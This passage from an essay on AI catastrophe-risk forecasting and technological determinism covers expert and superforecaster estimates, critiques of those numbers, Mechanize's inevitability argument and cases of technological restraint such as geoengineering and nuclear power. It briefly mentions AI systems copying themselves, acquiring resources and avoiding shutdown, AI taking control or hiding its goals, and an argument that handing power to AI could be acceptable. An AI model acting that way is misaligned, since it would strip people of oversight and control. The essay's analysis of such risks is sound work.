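Neither question covers a loss of control that leaves most people alive, so the total risk of an AI catastrophe could be higher than the extinction figures. The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about other dangers. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

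When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among different risks, experts and superforecasters both still gave AI the largest share. Even someone who thinks nuclear war is more likely could reasonably do this, because an extra dollar may achieve more in a field that has received little money.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side changed the other's mind much, although they had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't be tested soon. That could explain stubborn optimism as well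 as pessimism, but they found the extreme forecasts among the worried.

The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports on a smaller, more intensive follow-up in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their views the most. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

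The two groups agreed far more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as a collapse in population or very low well-being, within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly things could go wrong. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that people would have time to respond. The argument that people will correct course relies on the same premise.

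More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew on 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about disasters in May and June 2026. The median expert estimated the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity as follows:

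| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow until 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid until 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Without assuming any particular rate of progress, the experts gave probabilities of 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 5% estimate is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but the two projects recruited different kinds of people, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried.

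Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. The superforecasters are evidently willing to predict harm from AI, but they doubt it will reach the scale of all humanity.

The panel's next survey, in June and July, covered the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The same experts expect rapid progress to save many lives and also to make mass death about five times as likely.

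AI systems now make such forecasts too. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) combined the answers of four leading models, whose median probability for the same kind of AI disaster was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' 2050 figures ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark that July, but that benchmark consists of questions that resolve soon. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to learn how the models' skill declines on less traditional questions. The models' training data presumably also includes a lot of human writing about AI risk, so their agreement with worried experts isn't independent evidence.

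### What do mistakes about progress tell us about catastrophe?

We can't yet check forecasts for 2100, but some of the tournament's short-term questions have resolved. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions with what had happened. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

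Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend.

By October 2026, the underestimates of AI progress had become much larger. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months tended to arrive within six to eighteen months.

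The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, who had publicly argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

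Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them thought AI would have no large effect on national output or employment by now, a view Todd shares, and it hasn't had one. So people underestimated what AI could do, but not how much it would change the world so far. The second kind of forecast is relevant here because a catastrophe would be a change in the world.

The mistakes about progress should still raise the estimates of anyone whose optimism depended on slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% on that assumption, compared with 0.225% for extinction by AI without the assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The questions were worded slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that faster progress multiplies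 the estimated risk by roughly three to five.

This also means that proving the superforecasters wrong about progress would leave most of the disagreement in place. Even assuming such AI arrives, they still put the risk at a sixth of the experts' estimate. The remaining disagreement is about whether the systems would have dangerous goals, whether people would hand them power, and whether anybody could stop them in time. Solving hard mathematics problems is some evidence of capability, but little evidence about these questions.

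The worried experts were less wrong about AI, but that seems a weak reason to trust them more about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried than the rest. With only 38 questions, most of them unrelated to AI, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship, but it does rule out the possibility that the good forecasters are all on one side.

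Faster progress may also matter because it leaves governments and other institutions less time to adapt. Optimists and pessimists in the 2026 panel agreed that this raises the risk. If forecasters expected decades of preparation and there are only a few years, a risk estimate that depended on those decades is too low. The size of the error depends on how useful the extra time would have been, which no benchmark measures.

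### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Some critics think governments should ignore these estimates altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI. The first is to count past cases, but no reference class tells us anything about losing control of superintelligent machines. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit from thousands of small impacts and the laws of physics, but nobody has such a theory for technology and politics. The third is to rely on the judgement of somebody with a good forecasting record.

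Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the third is the most original. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with a rival who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The rival overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet they calculate that the first forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to be almost certain of a better score under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

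These figures assume that the two answer different questions, so that luck affects each of them separately. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough under the first rule, or roughly a thousand if all the questions were about events with a probability below 1%. A tournament of that size is conceivable, but it would show only that somebody is good at judging the kinds of rare events it covered. That skill might not carry over to AI, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

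Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens, so cautious forecasters round up. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why the estimates could be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom carries the burden of proof.

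They objected to using the risk estimates to justify drastic policies. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths seems to justify such measures, but they think a government that restricts open AI models owes the people who lose out a better reason than a guess. They don't object to forecasts of concrete milestones, and Narayanan co-wrote the expert panel's first report. They also advised anyone who did use the risk estimates to prefer those of the superforecasters, because trained forecasters tend to do better than specialists. Later checks have weakened that advice, at least for AI, where the superforecasters did worse.

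Aryeh Englander, a reader, replied that uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase the risk, which is itself a judgement about probability with no reference class to support it. They also wanted policies that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Englander asked why governments shouldn't also want policies that help if the risk is high. If we can't tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, a good policy has to do reasonably well in either case, and ruling out every restriction in advance fails that test just as badly as shutting down the industry would.

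Defenders of forecasting add that people who avoid numbers still make estimates, only vaguer ones. "Negligible" can mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another. Numbers also make it easier to track changes in opinion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still printing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars between states have happened many times before, so this example supports forecasting in general more than it supports forecasting extinction.

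Another reader objected that forecasts of AI catastrophe lack a clear baseline, a problem more data wouldn't solve. An estimate of the danger from an asteroid can assume that nobody tries to deflect it, which helps in deciding whether to try. But AI companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them, so two forecasters who both answer 5% may be imagining very different amounts of safety work. This makes the headline figures less useful to a government, although it can instead ask for forecasts under particular policies, as the panel did for slow and rapid progress.

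The philosopher David Thorstad objects more narrowly to high estimates. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he goes through the dangers that effective altruists and their allies worry about and argues that the evidence supports much lower figures than they give. Suspiciously, the estimates tend to be highest where the evidence is hardest to examine. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, which researchers have studied extensively, and at 1 in 10 for AI. Thorstad makes similar complaints about Carlsmith's calculation, and thinks that people who make such large claims should give much stronger arguments than they have so far.

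Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. The risks that scientists understand best include old natural ones, such as asteroids and volcanoes, which humanity has survived for at least 200,000 years. In a 2019 paper, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used that record to argue that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. We have no such record for AI that hasn't been built yet, so we should expect the widest range of estimates there. But this explains only why a high estimate for AI could be right. Thorstad is right that the lack of an upper limit isn't an argument for any particular figure, such as 10%, so anyone who gives one still has to argue for it.

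Thorstad also disputes one of the main arguments for a high estimate. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that self-improving AI systems will probably run into diminishing returns, because good ideas get harder to find and a single bottleneck can slow down a whole process. The progress that Todd describes is evidence against anyone who expected returns to diminish by 2026. It doesn't refute Thorstad's argument, which is about how far self-improvement can go, and a process can speed up for years before it slows down. But if systems only somewhat more capable than people could take control, as Cappelen and colleagues think possible, diminishing returns would have to set in soon to prevent it.

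## Does technology follow a fixed course?

If diminishing returns don't prevent AI that could take control, perhaps people could decide not to build it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize think people have no such choice, because technology follows a course that nobody can change for long. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

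This definition combines a claim about how technology develops with a claim about how it affects us. Technology could develop by its own logic and still leave people free to decide how to use it. Only the claim about development implies that somebody will build dangerous AI.

### Do machines make history?

The economist Robert Heilbroner examined both claims in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He started from Karl Marx's line that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords, and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists.

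Heilbroner thought inventions come in a rough order. He pointed out that different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead, and that scientists can often predict its general direction decades in advance. He also expected an order because people can't apply knowledge they don't have or build machines whose parts their workshops can't make. Hero of Alexandria had a small steam engine in antiquity, but even in the eighteenth century James Watt struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder.

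These constraints explain why some inventions can't come early, but not why they must come at all. The evidence from predictions is also mixed. For example, AI researchers correctly predicted that AI would solve famous mathematical problems, but they were wrong about the date by nearly three decades.

Heilbroner was more cautious about how machines affect society. Steam-powered factories needed workers who kept fixed hours and managers who supervised them, but the Soviet Union ran such factories without capitalists. Society also influences which inventions catch on. The French and then the English tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner called for a "soft determinism" that leaves room for such influences.

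He also thought that determinism is truer in some periods than in others. Technology seems to follow its own course when markets and science drive it forward and the institutions that could guide it are still "rudimentary". If he was right, stronger public control could make technology less deterministic.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, classified the forms of determinism in 2015 and discussed them again in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

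| Form | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous technology | Technology follows its own logic, and people serve it | Lewis Mumford's picture of people as cogs in "the Machine" |
| Technological politics | People build their political aims into technology, which then shapes how others behave | Straight Parisian boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots |
| Technological momentum | Large systems become hard to change once people have invested in them | Spread-out cities that depend on cars |
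| Unintended consequences | Technology has important effects that nobody chose | Antibiotics, which led to resistant bacteria |
| Military–economic adaptationism | Competition forces societies to adopt what makes them stronger | Japan's rapid industrialisation after 1853 |

Some of these give little reason for fatalism. The boulevards show that planners had a great deal of control, even if rioters had less. Momentum makes early choices more important because people may be unable to reverse them later. Military–economic adaptationism is the most serious challenge to human choice, since it explains how a society could end up with a technology that most of its members never wanted.

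### How competition could choose for us

Many historians and sociologists reject determinism in favour of constructivism, the view that people's ideas, interests and arguments shape technology. When they study inventions closely, they find dead ends and rival designs, and conclude that even the bicycle's form was not settled in advance. Scholars who study economic growth over centuries are more likely to be determinists.

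In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe argues that both can be right, each at its own scale. He imagines some scientists who find that wind makes ripples and others who find that stones make waves. Another notices that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The others can't find the moon's influence in any ripple, but they would be wrong to deny the tides.

People have observed countless tides, though, and only one history of modern technology, so it is much harder to tell whether a pattern in that history would repeat. A pattern over centuries may also leave a lot undecided over the next ten years, the period that most concerns people worried about AI.

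To explain the large-scale pattern, Dafoe proposes a mechanism that works roughly like this:

1. Groups adopt technologies and ways of life for many different reasons.
2. Some of these choices bring more wealth or military power than others.
3. Groups that made those choices expand, and their rivals either copy them or lose resources to them.
4. Eventually, most surviving groups live in ways that make them competitive, whatever people originally wanted.

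This can happen without many wars, because people copy a stronger rival when they fear what might happen if they don't. Dafoe compares such copying to testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building the plane and waiting for it to crash.

How long a group can refuse a new technology depends on how large an advantage the technology gives. Suppose groups using it start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 1%. They will have half of all wealth after about 234 years. If their wealth grows by 10% a year instead, it takes only about 54. This simple model leaves out conquest and imitation, which would shorten these times, and agreements between groups, which could lengthen them.

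Dafoe's main historical example is Japan. In the seventeenth century its rulers brought gunmaking under central control, and guns became much less important there for about two hundred years. The Japanese never gave them up entirely, though Dafoe says they forgot how to make them. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to demand trade. Within about fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

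Japan's choice lasted only as long as stronger countries left Japan alone, which fits Dafoe's mechanism well. But it lasted two centuries, long enough to matter to the people living there. Dafoe's interviewer points out that the sea protected Japan, while a state on the Asian steppe would have had no such protection. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in modern times, although fear of falling behind a rival still influences governments.

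Competition rewards strength, which isn't the same as human welfare. Farming seems to have made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years, but it spread anyway. We also can't rely on competition to weed out technologies that could destroy us. If a reckless society ruins only itself, more careful societies can take its place. But if a kind of AI makes its users richer for ten years and then kills everybody, it will spread during those ten years, and no careful society will survive.

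### The case that AI is already on its way

Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize to help automate the whole economy, and their October 2025 essay is the fullest recent case that this will happen anyway. They say humanity is less like a ship's captain than like a stream flowing into a valley. People can put up barriers, but the water still gets to the bottom. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so technologies can appear only in a certain order.
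2. Once the earlier ones exist, somebody soon invents the next.
3. If a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages, nobody can prevent its development.
4. AI that can do every job offers such advantages.
5. So people will develop it.

They support the second premise partly with examples of simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.

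There are many cases of multiple invention, but a long list doesn't show how common they are. According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented about 150 in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. The essay also reports tentative estimates by Matt Clancy, who studies research on innovation, that around 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented in the next decade. If that chance stayed the same every decade, the chance of reinvention within a century would be about 57%.

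These estimates may understate how replaceable inventors are, because people have little reason to reinvent something they can look up. But important inventions probably attract more rivals than ordinary ones, so the telephone isn't a typical case. The estimates fit better with the idea that many inventions would have come eventually than with the idea that they would have come soon.

Even if every inventor had a close rival, this would show only that no single inventor was indispensable. If Bell had given up on the telephone, the world would still have got it from Gray, but a law against telephones would have applied to both men. Simultaneous discovery is therefore better evidence about what one AI company can prevent than about what governments can prevent together.

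Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium had made a similar case from independent invention, and added that some trends in technology, such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), continue despite attempts to shift them. But a smooth trend can still depend on effort. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, researchers would need sixteen times as much effort after 52 years to keep up the same pace, and someone would have to keep deciding to fund it.

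Barnett and colleagues cite the Aztecs and the Spanish as evidence from isolated societies. When the two peoples met in 1519, their ancestors had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies with the example of the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't use them for carts, although the Maya built long, raised roads. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago objects that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. Whether or not the usual explanation is right, two societies can use the same idea very differently, and a list of similarities proves little until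 we also count the differences.

A determinist might answer that ancient societies don't tell us much about modern ones. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas considers five ways to decide which societies count as technological civilisations: familiar features such as monuments and roads, lasting art, good treatment of their people, resilience, and contributions to the Industrial Revolution. Maas finds none satisfactory. For example, if we count only societies that built monuments and roads, then all technological civilisations built them by definition.

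The appeal to the Industrial Revolution is the most plausible of these. Heilbroner later argued that capitalism creates an "economic force field" that makes technology's path easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient Rome. Maas replies that historians still disagree about whether coal, printing, culture or something else made industrialisation possible, so we don't know which earlier technologies matter. He recommends including a wide range of societies and then judging how much each can teach us.

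That seems right, though modern societies may still deserve more weight because they are more like ours. Excluding the others also wouldn't help Barnett and colleagues much. They can't count Aztec street grids as evidence and then dismiss Mesoamerican wheels. If they dropped both, they would have only modern societies, which provide far fewer independent tests because they trade with, fight and copy each other.

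Their evidence closest to AI is about computing power. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe similarly told 80,000 Hours that important ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. He thinks that if the ideas had come after cheap computers, somebody would soon have found them, because any doctoral student could have afforded to experiment.

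This is a good argument that large language models couldn't have come much earlier, but a weaker one that they couldn't have come much later. The two-year gap shows how quickly a well-funded company used the computing power when it was already trying to. If nobody were willing to spend $100 million on training a model, and the cost of computing halved every two years, the price of the same training would take about 27 years to fall to $10,000. Better methods would shorten the wait, but it could still be long enough to matter.

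Drago thinks several decisions sped up AI by decades, including Google's publication of the research behind today's language models, the donations used to found OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT. It is hard to establish that they sped it up by that much, since others might have made similar decisions a few years later. But even a few years could greatly affect how well prepared people are.

### From all technologies to irresistible ones

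Barnett and colleagues first claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". They later discuss exceptions, saying that people can restrict nuclear power because it has substitutes, and that human cloning would take too long to give anyone a large advantage. By the end, they claim only that people can't prevent technologies with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

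The narrower claim is more plausible, but most of their evidence is for the broader one. We can learn little from aluminium smelting and street grids about what happens when people try hard to hold back a very tempting technology, because that requires cases in which people did try.

As Drago points out, the narrower claim could also become impossible to refute if we judge whether a technology's advantage was overwhelming by whether people developed it. Barnett and colleagues could avoid this by saying in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be, and then checking whether anybody has ever given one up, but they haven't set such a threshold. The claim that every technology will arrive "eventually" has the same problem, since no delay could disprove it.

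Even if the narrower claim is true, whether it applies to dangerous AI depends on what people know. AI that its owners can't control isn't an advantage to them, so a company that understood the danger would have little reason to build it. The danger comes from systems that look useful but turn out to be uncontrollable, as in Carlsmith's calculation. Competition may make AI more likely without making it inevitable that people mistake a dangerous system for a useful one. Better tests could reduce those mistakes even if nobody could stop the race for useful AI.

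Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power when they were too expensive to compete, and manufacturers learned to make the equipment cheaply as they produced more of it. Barnett and colleagues could reply that they already make an exception for fields with many substitutes, such as energy. But the subsidies helped create a good substitute where none had existed. They worked by changing which technology was competitive, so they are compatible with Dafoe's mechanism and still count against fatalism.

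Drago wants people to do the same for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues think such AI will lose in the long run. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without help. Drago answered that tools for workers were already producing value, while AI agents were still unreliable. This was fair in 2025, but by September 2026 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The case for AI that helps workers now depends much more on whether people would pay for it, or governments would support it, when full automation also works.

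### Can anybody still steer?

In another reply to Mechanize, Ilija Lichkovski argued that a few people and moments have an outsized influence on history. The LessWrong writer senyakk, a colleague, describes and criticises that argument in *Human agency at stake*.

Stanislav Petrov may have helped prevent a nuclear war by recognising a false alarm, but he had no influence over whether nuclear weapons existed. His case shows that individuals can affect whether a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe, but not that they can stop people from building the technology.

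Lichkovski also thinks that small differences between histories grow over time, but this depends on whether anything corrects them. Competition can correct them, because groups that have fallen behind have a reason to catch up. But it can also turn a small early lead into a permanent one.

Both sides can use the history of movable type. Chinese printers had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it had its greatest early effect in Europe, where printers needed far fewer characters. Senyakk still sees convergence, since computers can now print any script easily. Technology may converge over a thousand years, but the people who lived in between had very different access to books. Senyakk concludes that automation is inevitable but that people can still decide who benefits from it.

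Jan Kulveit, whose work on a gradual loss of human control is discussed above, thinks Barnett and colleagues overlook how societies might change. People don't coordinate well today, but Kulveit argues that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless.

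One commenter objected that such a civilisation might take 100 to 500 years to emerge, while the problem with AI will arrive in 10 to 50. This is a strong objection to waiting for a new kind of civilisation, but a weaker one to more modest cooperation, since governments can agree on a few limits without agreeing about everything. Another commenter pointed out that a car can stop because the driver brakes or because it hits a wall. Even if full automation is inevitable, whether people survive it could depend on how quickly it comes.

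In the same discussion, Barnett replied that a pause wouldn't meaningfully reduce the risk of a violent AI takeover, which he considers unlikely, and that faster progress could save billions of lives. He also said it would probably be good, or at least morally neutral, if people willingly transferred power to AI through legal and economic processes. A permanent transfer would be a lasting loss of human control, which many people consider a catastrophe even if it happens peacefully. The case for speeding up AI therefore depends on estimates of risk and on values as well as on inevitability, since people would have a good reason to delay full automation if it were both inevitable and terrible.

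Dafoe, by contrast, thinks it is worth trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. His example is the seat belt, which in principle somebody could have invented before the car. But he told 80,000 Hours that this is usually difficult. You have to find two technologies that are both within reach, predict where each would lead, and choose something that others wouldn't have developed anyway.

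This last problem also affects work on AI safety. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop methods for training models with human feedback. Those methods also made chatbots much more useful, so Dafoe suggests that, without these researchers, companies might have found something similar perhaps two years later. He still thinks safety research is a very good bet, especially on problems that companies have little reason to solve in time, such as advanced AI that hides its goals.

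### What would happen if history ran again?

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He thought a tiny early change would lead to very different animals. We can also ask whether technology would turn out differently if its history ran again. A process is path-dependent if early events, including accidents, have a lasting effect on where it ends up.

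This can happen with a bag that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. After thousands of draws, the share of red balls settles and barely changes from then on. If they start again, it will probably settle at a different figure, and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The bag always fills up, but the first few draws have a large influence on the final mix of colours.

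Technologies can gain a similar advantage when more people use them. Typists still use the QWERTY keyboard partly because earlier typists learned it. There are also far more possible inventions than anyone could try, so different societies might explore different ones. For example, there are about 166 million ways to choose three components from a set of 1,000.

There are limits to this. Most combinations are probably useless, and the useful ones depend on the same laws of nature everywhere. Inventors can also look ahead and compare designs, which evolution can't do. An early lead doesn't protect a technology from a much better one. People had invested heavily in horses but still switched to cars. Dafoe thinks claims of path dependence in technology are "probably overstated" because the route people took was often the most practical one available.

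The evidence for a rough order of discovery is therefore strong, because some inventions require others. It is also plausible that an industrial world with many competing researchers will eventually find most technologies that are very useful and not too hard to discover. There is much less support for a fixed date, and less still for a fixed form or use. Language models could not be built before powerful computers, but that doesn't mean companies must give them control of power grids or train them in ways that produce unwanted goals.

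These differences matter even if someone will certainly build advanced AI. A later date would give researchers more time to make it safe, and its form and use affect what happens if they fail.

### Arguments about AI are partly arguments about history

People who agree about how today's AI works can still expect very different futures, because they disagree about how technology usually changes. Fisher and Severini make this argument about whether human-level AI would transform society, for better or worse. They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is only likely. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-term forecasts, and weak skeptics make such forecasts but expect slower progress.

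In their account, the dispute depends on whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will keep accelerating. People argued about acceleration long before computers. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production to predict that progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025 at the latest.

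The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a similar prediction. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but expects a new one to take over each time, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, thinks that progress as a whole will level off too. The two can look at the same data and disagree because the curves are almost identical at first. If a quantity *x* is heading for a ceiling *K*, a common model gives its growth rate as

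*r*(1 − *x*/*K*),

while exponential growth has the constant rate *r*. At 1% of the ceiling, the first rate is still 99% of the second, so even very good early data can't show where the ceiling is. Modis once used a curve of this kind to estimate that internet use would level off at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini note that it has since reached about 92% in the United States.

Fisher and Severini go too far when they describe the main disagreements as subjective and philosophical, because some of the sceptical arguments they discuss make testable claims. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, argued that AI that learns from people won't outperform them where there is no clear measure of success. AI's results in mathematics don't refute this, because a computer can check a proof, but results in fields such as management could. Historical assumptions matter most for questions we can't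 yet test, such as how societies will respond to AI far more capable than today's.

People's beliefs about history can also change what happens next. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini warn that belief in a coming transformation creates this kind of pressure. A government that thinks advanced AI is inevitable has a reason to build it before its rivals do, and rivals who see this have a reason to hurry too. If advanced AI then arrives early, people may take that as proof that nobody could have stopped it.

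## Which tempting technologies have people held back, and why?

Barnett and colleagues end up claiming only that people can't refuse a technology with large, quick advantages. To test that, we need cases in which people decided not to develop or use a technology despite a strong incentive to do so, as well as cases in which they tried to hold one back and failed.

Matthijs Maas introduced the larger of the two main collections of such cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Maas has counted about 160 candidates, but says many need much more investigation. Some are clearly restraint. For example, nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Others are harder to classify. For centuries England had no mechanised sawmills because inventors and investors wrongly believed that Parliament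 had banned them. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody thought of it until 1733, rather than because anyone held it back.

*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test. It counts a technology as a "resisted temptation" only if people gave it up over harms that the decision-makers wouldn't soon suffer themselves, such as risks to distant people. Jeffrey Heninger has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials for the group. AI Impacts lists a dozen or so other cases, such as fracking and airships, that it hasn't investigated.

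Both collections come from searches for restraint, so they don't show how often it works. To know that, we would also need a list of the tempting technologies that people went ahead with. Still, a single clear exception would refute the claim that people "can't refuse" a tempting technology.

### Six attempts

Heninger studied a kind of geoengineering that would cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year. Until 2006, scientists had a taboo against publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than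 50 papers appeared a year.

Outdoor geoengineering experiments are still very difficult to carry out. Researchers attempted two between 2010 and March 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so it gets little funding, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. Governments won't use the technology because nobody has shown that it is safe, which would require experiments. Heninger thinks the risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. If governments can't tell whether that is true, though, some of their restraint is ordinary caution, and they may be giving up less than the trillions suggest.

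Nuclear power is a better-documented sacrifice. In 1964 protesters near San Francisco defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay, and local campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations. They never won a national ban, but American regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while plants were already under construction. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. The study estimates that getting another 20% of American electricity from nuclear power would prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year if it replaced gas and 20,000 if it replaced coal. Replacing coal would also save about $16 billion a year if the country could build reactors as cheaply as South Korea does.

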